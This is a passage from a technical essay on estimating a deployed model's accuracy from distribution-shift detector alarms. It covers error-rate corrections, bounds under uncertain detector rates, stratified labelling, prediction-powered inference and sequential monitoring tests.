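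Dobi and colleagues deal with a similar problem at Pinterest, where daily estimates of rule-breaking content are correlated across days. They give a formula for how this correlation affects the variance of a seven-day average. If the correlation were 0.5 between neighbouring days and halved with each further day, the variance would be 2.4 times as large as under independence. They treat the calculation that assumes independence as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

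Another remedy is to resample whole clusters when calculating an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Comments on the same paper are related, so each of 10,000 repetitions resampled 82 whole papers with replacement and recalculated the share of similar pairs. Each repetition also drew a new TPR and TNR, so the interval reflects uncertainty from the small calibration set of 164 pairs as well as from the sample of papers.

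An operator could resample whole days or camera sessions in the same way. The method still assumes the same error rates everywhere, so it would not detect the change from snow to dusk.

### When the reported error rates are wrong

Morris and colleagues warn researchers to distinguish the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. A test with a synthetic detector blurs this distinction if it uses the same TPR and TNR to generate the verdicts and to correct them. The fourth stress test uses two sets of rates, one true and one reported.

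*Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* separates them in this way.

A 2025 study of how long people keep testing positive for the coronavirus had to assume a value for the test's sensitivity, because it could not be inferred from the study's data. The simulations therefore used one sensitivity to generate the test results and another to analyse them, and in one of the four scenarios the true sensitivity varied. The estimates remained acceptable as long as the sensitivity was not too low.

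The researcher can draw a shift detector's reported rates at random from a simulated calibration set to show the effect of having few labelled examples. They can instead add a fixed amount to the true rates to show the effect of a calibration set that is too easy.

Even a small mistake can cause as much error as was reported for the grid. For a detector with a reported balanced accuracy of 0.75, overstating the TNR by 0.05 makes an unshifted stream appear 10% shifted.

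Fiedler shows that the formula for the bias caused by wrong error rates is also useful on real data. In one test, a judge's error rates on one model's mathematics answers were used to correct its verdicts on another model's answers. The formula predicted that the second model's estimated accuracy would be 0.054 too low, and it was 0.073 too low. Fiedler attributes the difference to noise in the small calibration sets.

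### Reporting the results

The next table compares the stress tests for the running example. The shift rate is 0.4, the window holds 1,000 verdicts, and the true value is the share of shifted inputs in the window. The table's values come from formulas, so they have no Monte Carlo error.

| Synthetic detector | Bias in shift rate | Standard error of shift rate | Bias in accuracy | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
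|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 15.8% |
| TPR falls to 0.5 as dusk replaces snow | −0.17 | 0.018 | +0.117 | 25.4% |
| More misses where the model is wrong (detector C) | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 18.2% |
| Clustered errors, r = 0.9 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 | 15.8% |
| TNR reported as 0.95, really 0.90 | +0.04 | 0.014 | −0.027 | 15.8% |

No single column shows all four problems. Mean absolute error, the measure in the central study, combines bias with noise and drops the sign of the error. Operators need the sign because an accuracy estimate that is 0.1 too high may keep an unsafe model running, while one that is 0.1 too low may only trigger an unnecessary check.

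Researchers should also report results separately for each shift rate. An average over rates from 0 to 1 gives a stream with 90% shifted inputs as much weight as one with 10%, even though many systems will rarely receive so many shifted inputs. The dusk error, for example, is only 0.02 at a rate of 0.05 but 0.43 when all inputs are shifted.

The results should include the window length, batch size, number of repetitions and any clipping, since each can change the apparent minimum for a usable detector. Plotting the real detectors on the same grid by their TPR and TNR shows which synthetic results apply to them.

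The stress tests can also interact. Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together where possible, because changing one at a time from a base case cannot reveal interactions. For instance, a detector that misses most dusk scenes will also miss several scenes in a row, because dusk scenes arrive together. The operator's estimate would then be too low on average and vary more from one window to the next.

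## What can be concluded when the error rates are uncertain

Unlike a researcher running a simulation, an operator knows the detector's error rates only roughly and can't check them from the alarm log. But the operator can assume a range for each error rate instead of a single value, and work out which shift rates and accuracies are compatible with the alarms.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

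Garg and colleagues derived the impossibility result described earlier from a more precise one. Suppose a developer knows the labelled training distribution perfectly and knows exactly how often each input occurs in deployment. The developer can determine the accuracy of any given classifier from this information if and only if it also determines how likely each label is for each deployed input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task.

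If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the developer can calculate the classifier's accuracy by averaging over the inputs. To prove the converse, suppose two sets of label probabilities fit everything the developer knows but differ on some inputs. Consider a classifier that, on each of those inputs, chooses a label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. It makes more errors under the first set, but its inputs and outputs are the same under both, so the developer cannot use them to determine which error rate is correct.

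A small example shows how this can happen with two ordinary kinds of shift. A classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a dark spot. In training, the spot appeared in 400 of 500 ill patients and 200 of 500 healthy ones, so the classifier was right 70% of the time. In deployment, the spot appears in 480 of 1,000 scans, down from 600 in training.

| What changed | Ill patients with a spot | Healthy patients without one | Accuracy |
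|---|---|---|---|
| Spots became rarer, but a spot means the same as before | 320 | 390 | 0.71 |
| The illness became rarer, but ill and healthy patients look the same as before | 160 | 480 | 0.64 |

The first row shows covariate shift, and the second shows label shift. The scans are identical in both rows, so any shift detector that examines them gives the same output. If the change is neither kind of shift, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

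In a similar example with two bell curves, Garg and colleagues state that the two kinds of shift lead to different error rates for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because if both classes are equally common in training, a threshold halfway between the curves has the same error rate under either shift. The general result still holds, since it requires only one classifier whose error rates differ.

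More data doesn't help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. A list of every possible label would always be correct but useless. Their proof uses two deployments with identical inputs but different labels. Any method that reliably includes the right label in both, without seeing labels from either, has to return needlessly long lists in one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

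Narrower bounds on accuracy require stronger assumptions. Without any assumptions, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The event tree gives a single number because it assumes that four measured quantities (TPR, TNR, a_in and a_out) stay the same in deployment.

### Bounds on the shift rate

In the deployment where dusk scenes replaced snow scenes, the true shift rate was 0.4, the detector's TPR had fallen to 0.5, and its alarm rate was 0.26. An operator who still assumed a TPR of 0.8 estimated the shift rate at 0.23.

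A more cautious operator might allow for a TPR anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95 and a TNR from 0.88 to 0.92. With a higher TPR, fewer shifted inputs are needed to explain the same alarms. With a higher TNR, fewer of the alarms are false, so more of them must come from shift. The lowest possible shift rate therefore combines the highest TPR with the lowest TNR, and the highest combines the lowest TPR with the highest TNR:

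lowest p = (0.26 − 0.12) / (0.95 − 0.12) = 0.17

highest p = (0.26 − 0.08) / (0.50 − 0.08) = 0.43

The true value of 0.4 lies within this range. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the TPR. Knowing that the TNR was 0.9 would still leave a range of 0.19 to 0.40, while knowing that the TPR was 0.8 would narrow it to 0.21 to 0.25.

These figures assume an unlimited number of verdicts. With a window of 1,000 verdicts, the 95% interval for the alarm rate is 0.233 to 0.287, which widens the range for the shift rate to between 0.14 and 0.49.

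In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2023) gives the same formula for medical tests but warns that it can be too cautious when a test's two error rates are linked. Whether the link narrows the range of possible shift rates depends on its direction. If the operator is unsure how good the detector is, the TPR and TNR are likely to be high together or low together. If the TPR rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in step with a rise in the TNR from 0.88 to 0.92, the shift rate must be between 0.21 and 0.37. But if the detector's scores have drifted relative to its threshold, a higher TPR comes with a lower TNR. This can produce the combinations that give the widest range, so knowing about the link may not narrow it at all.

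Obradović studied uncertainty caused by errors in the reference test, which here corresponds to the labels in the calibration data. Suppose half of a calibration set is shifted, the shift labels are right 90% of the time, and the detector agrees with them 90% of the time. The detector could be perfect, with every disagreement due to a wrong label, or its TPR and TNR could both be as low as 0.8, if it is wrong on every mislabeled input and on some others. An alarm rate of 0.26 would then mean a shift rate between 0.10 and 0.26. Treating the two error rates as unrelated would widen that range to between 0.08 and 0.33.

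Such errors can be large in practice. In one study's final results, a rapid coronavirus test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with a laboratory test that itself misses some. Assuming that the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%. Overstating a shift detector's TPR in the same way would make shift look rarer than it is.

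### Bounds on accuracy

With a_in at 0.93, an operator who expects shifts like those in NICO++ might set a_out between 0.24 and 0.27, the range Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues measured on that dataset. Overall accuracy is lowest when the shift rate is at the top of its range and a_out is at the bottom, and highest in the opposite case.

| Assumptions | Shift rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.8, TNR 0.9, a_out 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.775 |
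| TPR 0.5 to 0.95, TNR 0.88 to 0.92, a_out 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Same TPR and TNR, a_out unknown but no higher than a_in | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| Same TPR and TNR, a_out completely unknown | 0.17 to 0.43 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| True values | 0.40 | 0.658 |

The upper limit in the fourth row is above 0.93 because the model could, in principle, do better on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones. An operator who considers this implausible can use the third row.

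Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. The second row justifies keeping the system running if it needs an accuracy of at least 0.6, and stopping it if it needs 0.85. If the requirement is 0.7, we can't tell from the alarms whether the system meets it. The single estimate of 0.775 would wrongly suggest that the system was safely above that limit.

### A comparison with infection rates

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, epidemiologists faced a similar problem, made harder because only a small and unrepresentative part of the population had been tested. Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, assumed that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections and gave no false positives, and that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as everyone else.

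These assumptions put the share of Italians infected by 24 April 2020 between 0.3% and 16.9%. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about people who had not taken a test. Among those who had, the same assumptions imply an infection rate of about 12% to 17%. A shift detector usually examines every input, so untested cases are a problem only if it runs on a sample. But shift detectors raise false alarms, and their TPR on a new kind of shift may be much less certain than the sensitivity of a coronavirus test.

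The bounds were wide, but they implied that at least 0.26% of infected Italians had died, which contradicted speculation at the time that the disease was no deadlier than flu.

Stoye's paper also shows that the choice of which quantity to bound affects the result. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari had earlier assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct. Under that assumption, the upper bound on the infection rate can't fall below 40%, even if nobody tests positive. On the first day of data from Illinois, their upper bound was 46% and Stoye's was 13%. An operator who guesses what share of unflagged inputs are shifted makes the same mistake, because that guess, unlike ranges for the TPR and TNR, already contains an assumption about the shift rate.

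### When only the false-alarm rate is known

Developers can measure the TNR using ordinary data alone, but they may have no shifted examples that resemble what the model will meet. Suppose the operator knows that the TNR is 0.9 and knows nothing about the TPR. The fewest shifted inputs that could explain the alarms is the number needed if the detector catches every one:

p ≥ (t − (1 − TNR)) / TNR

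With an alarm rate of 0.26, the shift rate is at least 0.16 / 0.9, or about 0.18. There is no useful upper limit, because the detector might catch only 26% of shifted inputs, in which case every input could be shifted.

This one-sided result can still support a warning that accuracy is low. If the model's accuracy on shifted inputs, a_out, is at most 0.25, its overall accuracy is at most 0.93 − 0.18 × 0.68, or 0.81. At an alarm rate of 0.5, the upper limit falls to 0.63. A high alarm rate can therefore show that a model is doing badly, but a low one doesn't rule that out. The warning requires an upper limit on a_out, because without one the shift might be harmless.

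If the operator knows the TPR but not the TNR, the alarms give only an upper limit on the shift rate. With a TPR of 0.8 and an alarm rate of 0.26, at most 0.26 / 0.8, or about 33%, of inputs are shifted. The lower limit is zero, because all the alarms could be false.

### Shifts that leave no trace

If the detector flags shifted inputs at the same rate as ordinary ones, J is zero for that shift and the alarm rate stays the same however many inputs are shifted.

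Two of the six detectors that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested came close to this on OfficeHome, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51, or a J of 0.02. If shifted images replaced all the ordinary ones, these detectors' alarm rates would rise by an average of two percentage points, while the classifier's accuracy would fall from 0.39 to between 0.11 and 0.30. If the false-alarm rate were close to 0.5 and known exactly, an operator would need about 6,800 verdicts to detect the replacement reliably.

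A shift can also lower the alarm rate. For example, a new camera that smooths away fine detail might trigger fewer alarms from a detector that reacts to unusual detail. Such a shift can offset another that raises the alarm rate. In the running example, suppose 32% of inputs come from a shift that the detector flags only 5% of the time, and another 2% come from one that it flags 90% of the time. The remaining 66% are ordinary and cause false alarms at the usual rate of 10%. The total alarm rate is 0.016 + 0.018 + 0.066 = 0.10, the same as if there were no shift, so the corrected estimate of the shifted share is zero even though 34% of inputs are shifted.

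### One equation, many unknowns

With several kinds of shift, the alarm rate is the false-alarm rate plus a contribution from each kind. In the running example, the detector flags 90% of snow scenes and 40% of dusk scenes, compared with 10% of ordinary inputs. If s and d are the shares of all inputs that are snow and dusk scenes, then

t = 0.1 + 0.8s + 0.3d

An alarm rate of 0.26 is compatible with any mix for which 0.8s + 0.3d = 0.16. The table shows three such mixes and the accuracy each implies in the two cases from earlier sections. The model is right on 20% of snow scenes and 45% of dusk scenes in case A, and on 30% and 5% in case B.

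| Mix of shifts | Shift rate | Accuracy, case A | Accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow only | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 8% snow, 32% dusk | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Dusk only | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Here the operator knows every error rate and conditional accuracy exactly, and only the mix is unknown. In case B, that alone leaves the accuracy uncertain by 0.34.

The size of the uncertainty depends on how much accuracy the model loses for each extra alarm. For each kind of shift, this loss is the accuracy gap divided by the detector's J. In case A, the ratio is 0.73 / 0.8 = 0.91 for snow and 0.48 / 0.3 = 1.6 for dusk. In case B, it is 0.79 for snow and 2.9 for dusk. If the ratio were the same for every kind of shift, the alarm rate would determine the accuracy but not the shift rate. A detector is therefore most useful for estimating accuracy if it rarely flags mild shifts and often flags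 severe ones, even though missing mild shifts lowers its TPR.

A second detector gives a second equation. Suppose it also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 but flags 50% of snow scenes and 90% of dusk scenes. If its overall alarm rate is 0.388, the only mix that fits both detectors is 8% snow and 32% dusk. In general, the operator needs at least as many independent alarm rates as there are kinds of shift.

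This works only for kinds of shift that the developer has already sampled. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, studied when one can count members of a new class, assuming that the known classes look the same as before and only their proportions change. There must be some inputs that the new class never produces, and the known classes must have distinguishable patterns on those inputs. Otherwise, part of the new class could be mistaken for a change in the proportions of the known classes, and this can sometimes happen even when the condition is met.

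A single yes-or-no detector can't meet the condition if the stream may contain ordinary inputs, one known kind of shift and one unknown kind. Telling the two known groups apart requires both verdicts, but inputs of the unknown kind must also receive at least one of them. The operator can't determine the share of the unknown kind in this case, however many verdicts the detector gives.

A method that uses full inputs instead of the detector's verdicts can do better, but the obvious approach, which estimates the share of each known class separately and treats the remainder as new, is biased. When researchers tried it, errors accumulated across the classes and the estimate for the new class was far too low.

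### The smallest shift rate that can be detected

Even when the detector works as measured, sampling noise can hide a small amount of shift. To find the smallest shift rate that an operator can distinguish from zero, compare the alarm rate in a window of n verdicts with the false-alarm rate measured on m₀ ordinary calibration examples. Write f for the false-alarm rate, 1 − TNR. If nothing is shifted, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

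σ₀ = √( f(1 − f) · (1/n + 1/m₀) )

An operator who concludes that shift is present only when the difference is greater than 1.645 σ₀ will be wrong about 5% of the time when there is none. To detect shift with a probability of 95%, the true alarm rate has to exceed this threshold by another 1.645 standard errors. The smallest detectable shift rate is therefore about

p_min = 1.645 · (σ₀ + σ₁) / J

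where σ₁ = √( t(1 − t)/n + f(1 − f)/m₀ ) is the standard error when shift is present. It depends slightly on p through t, so the equation needs a few rounds of trial and error. The table gives the results for the running example.

| Verdicts in the window | 100 ordinary calibration examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

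The smaller of the two samples largely determines the limit. With 100 calibration examples, increasing the window from 1,000 verdicts to 10,000 lowers the limit only from 0.15 to 0.14. In the middle cell, a shift rate of 0.07 corresponds to a loss of accuracy of about 0.045, so smaller losses will often go unnoticed.

The smallest detectable shift rate is much higher for a weak detector. With 1,000 verdicts, 1,000 calibration examples and a TPR and TNR of 0.61, as in the earlier OfficeHome example, it is about 0.33. It also depends on the kind of shift. If the TPR in the running example is really 0.5, the middle cell rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

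Checking many windows doesn't remove the calibration error, because every window uses the same measured false-alarm rate. If that rate is too high by chance, the operator will tend to keep missing small shifts, and if it is too low, the operator will keep seeing shift that isn't there.

Edwards and colleagues analysed an HIV survey in which the corrected prevalence was 2.4%. It would have had to be roughly 6% to be distinguishable from zero.

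These limits also assume that the TNR has not changed since calibration. If it could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, an operator can be sure that some shift is present only if the alarm rate exceeds 0.12. If the true TNR is 0.92 and the TPR is 0.8, a shift rate of up to 0.04 / 0.72, or about 6%, can go undetected even with unlimited data.

### When the detector is silent

A log without alarms can hide many defects. In *Catching One in Five*, the quality gate for an AI agent that takes coffee orders passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting the alarm rate could not recover any of them.

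The gate failed because its design didn't use the quality scores that a language model judge gave each conversation. It blocked a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate passed every one. In an earlier set of 381, the gate blocked 121, all because the agent had stopped responding.

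For the defects that reviewers cared about, the gate's TPR was therefore close to zero. A quiet log would have looked the same whether 1% or 100% of conversations were defective. *Catching One in Five* concludes that only independent data, such as human review, can bound the true defect rate in this situation.

The absence of alarms puts an upper limit on the shift rate only if the operator can guarantee a minimum TPR. Suppose a detector raises no alarms on 100 independent inputs. If it catches at least half of all shifted inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that the shift rate is below 6%. If it might catch only a tenth, the limit rises to 30%. If it might catch fewer than 3%, the operator can't rule out any shift rate at that confidence level, even 100%.

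The gate's low detection rate doesn't suggest that shift detectors miss as much, because the gate checked whether the agent's outputs were faulty, not whether its inputs were unusual. The test conversations also contained an unusually large share of the defects that the gate was worst at catching. But the same algebra applies to both, and either can have a fault between its raw score and its final alarm. An operator can look for such a fault by logging the raw scores and occasionally feeding in inputs that are known to be shifted. If those inputs raise no alarms, the lack of alarms in the rest of the log is little evidence that no shift occurred. If they do, this shows only that the detector still catches that kind of shift.

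## Using a small labelled sample to check the estimate

If reviewers mark even 200 recent outputs as right or wrong, an operator can estimate accuracy without assuming that the detector's error rates and the model's conditional accuracies have stayed the same. The detector's results are still useful because they make each label more informative.

### Splitting the sample by verdict

Suppose the operator picks some flagged inputs and some unflagged ones at random from recent deployment, and a reviewer marks the model's output on each as correct or incorrect. Write a_flag for the model's accuracy on flagged inputs and a_pass for its accuracy on unflagged ones. Then

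accuracy = t · a_flag + (1 − t) · a_pass

The alarm rate t comes from the log, and the two accuracies come from the labels. The formula doesn't include TPR, TNR or the shift rate because it groups inputs by the detector's verdict, which the operator can see, rather than by whether they are shifted. The table shows the running example at a shift rate of 0.4.

| | Per 1,000 inputs | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
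|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 380 | 136 | 0.357 |
| Unflagged | 620 | 522 | 0.842 |
| All | 1,000 | 658 | 0.658 |

With 200 labels on a simple random sample, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is √(0.658 × 0.342 / 200), or 0.034. If the operator instead labels 76 flagged and 124 unflagged inputs, which matches their shares of the stream, it is

√(0.38² × 0.357 × 0.643 / 76 + 0.62² × 0.842 × 0.158 / 124) = 0.029

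A simple random sample would need about 265 labels to be as precise. Both figures apply when the log is long enough to determine the alarm rate accurately.

A bad detector makes this estimate less precise but cannot bias it. In the dusk example, the TPR has fallen to 0.5, and the event tree gives an accuracy of 0.775 when the true accuracy is 0.658. The labelled estimate is still right on average, and its standard error rises only to 0.032. The two estimates differ by 0.117, which is more than three standard errors even allowing for noise in the tree's estimate, so 200 labels would almost certainly reveal the tree's error. Reviewer mistakes do bias the labelled estimate, even when the detector is good.

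### Why the labels go out of date

The accuracies on flagged and unflagged inputs both depend on how common shift is.

| Shift rate | Alarm rate | Accuracy on flagged inputs | Accuracy on unflagged inputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.862 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.658 |

As shift becomes more common, shifted inputs make up more of both groups, and the accuracy in each group falls. An operator who measured these accuracies at a shift rate of 0.1 and still used them at a rate of 0.4 would estimate the model's overall accuracy at 0.80, which is 0.14 too high.

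The event tree can account for a change in the amount of shift, but not in the kind of shift. A fresh labelled sample reflects any change that happened before the operator drew it, but no later changes, so it makes sense to run the tree continuously and check it periodically against a new labelled sample.

### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged inputs

To estimate overall accuracy most precisely, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to the group's share of inputs multiplied by √(a(1 − a)), where a is the model's accuracy on that group. In the running example, that means labelling 89 flagged and 111 unflagged inputs. This is only negligibly more precise than the proportional split of 76 and 124, and an equal split does just as well. But an operator who used 180 of the 200 labels on flagged inputs, because most of the errors are there, would get a standard error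 of 0.052, which is worse than if they had ignored the detector.

Statisticians call this approach stratified sampling. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) applied it to classifiers by grouping inputs according to the classifier's scores. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) shows that with large groups a proportional split is never less precise than simple random sampling. The theoretically best split can be less precise if the operator misjudges how variable each group is.

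Fogliato and colleagues tested these methods on an image classifier, dividing inputs into ten groups by the predicted chance that the classifier was right. The reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another. More groups generally help, so an operator could also divide inputs by the detector's raw score or the model's confidence. Fogliato and colleagues caution that predictions of whether the classifier is right may be poor on out-of-distribution data, where the savings may shrink and it is safer to split the labels among groups in proportion to their size.

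The best way to divide the labels also depends on what the operator wants to know. In a system with a fail-safe, labels on flagged inputs don't help estimate the error rate among accepted outputs. If all 200 labels go to unflagged inputs, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.033 under the proportional split.

A fail-safe may also supply labels without extra labelling work, since a clinician who checks every flagged image finds out whether the model was right. If the operator adds 200 labels on unflagged images, the standard error of overall accuracy falls to 0.016. An estimate of overall accuracy from the clinician's labels alone would be far too low, because the model's accuracy on flagged inputs is 0.36.

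Pinterest's system for measuring rule-breaking content uses a more flexible version of the same idea. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, a risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the daily sample, but every item has some chance of selection. The estimate weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to that chance. If the risk score gets worse, the confidence intervals widen but the estimate stays unbiased.

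### Two ways to combine many verdicts with few labels

Recent research on this problem mostly concerns language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to these judgments gives an estimate of accuracy. A shift detector instead classifies inputs as shifted or not, so the same correction gives an estimate of the shift rate, which the operator still has to convert into an accuracy.

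The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which takes the accuracy implied by the automatic verdicts and adds the average difference between the truth and those verdicts, measured on the labelled sample. It works with any verdict that can be compared with the truth, so an operator can treat "no alarm" as a prediction that the output is correct. In the running example, 62% of inputs raise no alarm and 65.8% of outputs are correct, so the correction adds about 3.8 percentage points.

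A weighted version adjusts how much the verdicts count:

accuracy = labelled accuracy + λ · (unflagged share in the log − unflagged share in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives the plain method. With a long log, the best λ is a_pass − a_flag, which is 0.48 here. The next table compares the methods with 200 labels. The Rogan-Gladen method treats the detector's output as a judgement of whether each prediction is correct, and uses the same labels to measure the detector's error rates.

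| Method | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.034 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.034 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.029 |
| Sample split by verdict | 0.029 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.059 |

The weighted method matches the split sample because its best version is equivalent to averaging the labelled accuracy within each verdict, which Chen and colleagues proved for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples. They also proved that even the plain method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect.

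In the simulations, which used 2,000 items each, the weighted method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain method's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted ones.

A weak judge may add almost no information beyond the human labels. In the chatbot comparisons by Chen and colleagues, the weighted method gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The usual formula, applied to only the 41 to 49 human labels in each test, would have given narrower intervals, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

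Lee and colleagues compared two ways to estimate accuracy from a fixed number of human labels. One is to average the labels. The other is to use them to calibrate a judge, which then marks an unlimited number of answers, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for calibration to be better than averaging. When both are 0.9, calibration is better only if the true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

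### Which method survives a change in the data

The studies appear to disagree about which method to prefer. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen correction over prediction-powered inference based on old labels because only the correction still works when the true accuracy changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference for its precision, but they assume that the labels are a random sample of the data under evaluation and leave distribution shift to future work.

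Fiedler shows that the disagreement is mostly about where the labels come from. If researchers calibrate a judge on one model's answers and use it to evaluate another model, the weighted method is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction. Any method that reuses old calibration data this way has to divide by J, so it magnifies the effect of any change in the judge's error rates.

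In Fiedler's biology tests, a corrected comparison favoured the wrong model. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge and error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction gave an estimate that Gemma was less accurate by 0.330 (95% interval 0.194 to 0.493). With the same number of labels divided between the two models, weighted prediction-powered inference gave an estimate that Gemma was more accurate by 0.149.

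That was the right direction, but the interval of 0.059 to 0.237 still missed the true value. Fiedler blames the judge's poor quality. All the estimates relied on a single random split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so an unlucky split may also have contributed.

Fresh labels matter even more for a shift detector because, as with detector B earlier, the share of the model's errors that the detector flags depends on the shift rate. Old correctness labels are therefore unreliable with either method whenever the amount of shift changes. An operator without fresh labels should use the correction to estimate the shift rate and then apply the tree.

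For cases where labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the accuracy and the judge's error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range calculated from the labels. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction in mean squared error cuts the typical error by about 16%.

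### When labels arrive late

A label that takes three months to arrive reflects the model's accuracy three months ago. The operator should therefore draw the sample when the inputs arrive, store the detector's verdict and the model's output for each one, and count each label towards the period its input came from. The operator can then correct the estimate for that period. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest does something similar. When reviewers confirm that its labelling model has become biased, engineers measure the model's error rates again and recalculate the figures for the affected days.

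Labels that arrive early may not be representative. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 loans, and 80 of them will default within a year, 40 in the first six months. The lender can confirm a default as soon as it happens, but can confirm a good loan only at the end of the year. After six months it has 40 labels, all of them defaults. To avoid this bias, it has to wait until the end of the year, when it can label the whole sample, or choose an outcome that it can check for every loan at six months.

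Late labels are more useful if the reviewer also records whether each input was shifted. In the dusk example, a simple random sample of 200 inputs contains about 80 shifted ones, enough to measure the new TPR of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.056. The operator can put that value into the tree and apply it to today's alarm rate. Subtracting the old error of 0.117 from today's estimate would be wrong, because the error is proportional to the shift rate and would be only 0.03 at a shift rate of 0.1.

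The best division of labels changes again if the main aim is to measure the TPR. In *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994) calculated how many positive and negative results to verify when measuring a medical test's sensitivity (its TPR). Verifying extra positives roughly halves the total number of checks needed when the sensitivity is 0.3, but barely reduces it when the sensitivity is above 0.8. An operator who suspects that the detector misses most shifts should therefore check more than a proportional share of flagged inputs.

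### Testing for rising error as the system runs

An operator who tests daily for a rise in error at the 5% level has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 20 independent tests. Sequential tests limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelled test that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022. The test calculates an upper bound on the model's error before deployment and a lower bound, valid at all times simultaneously, on its average error since then. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, and its false-alarm guarantee holds for any kind of shift.

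The test averages over the whole deployment, so a long period of low error delays detection of a later rise. In the running example, suppose the error rate is 0.07 for the first 1,000 labelled inputs and then jumps to 0.342. With a tolerance of 0.05, the true average crosses the limit only after another 225 labels, and detecting the crossing takes more labels still. If the low-error period had lasted for 10,000 labels, the average would cross the limit after about 2,250 more.

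Other tests use a method called testing by betting to check for a violation at any time. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations Under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to monitor a model's risk with few assumptions about the shift.

In a simple version, the operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is above 0.12. Each error multiplies the stake by 2.76 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.76. If the error rate never exceeds 0.12, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the error rate were 0.342 from the start, the stake would reach 20 after about 20 labels. But a long period with few errors would shrink the stake to almost nothing, so practical versions adjust the size of the bets as results come in.

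*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds unlabelled inputs to the Podkopaev and Ramdas test. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model guesses the missing labels. The real labels correct for the second model's mistakes, as in prediction-powered inference, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the guesses are.

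In a test on an image classifier whose input images became noisier, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one. With a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only test at about step 530. The extra data shortened the delay by only 12% to 20%, even though the tests allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%.

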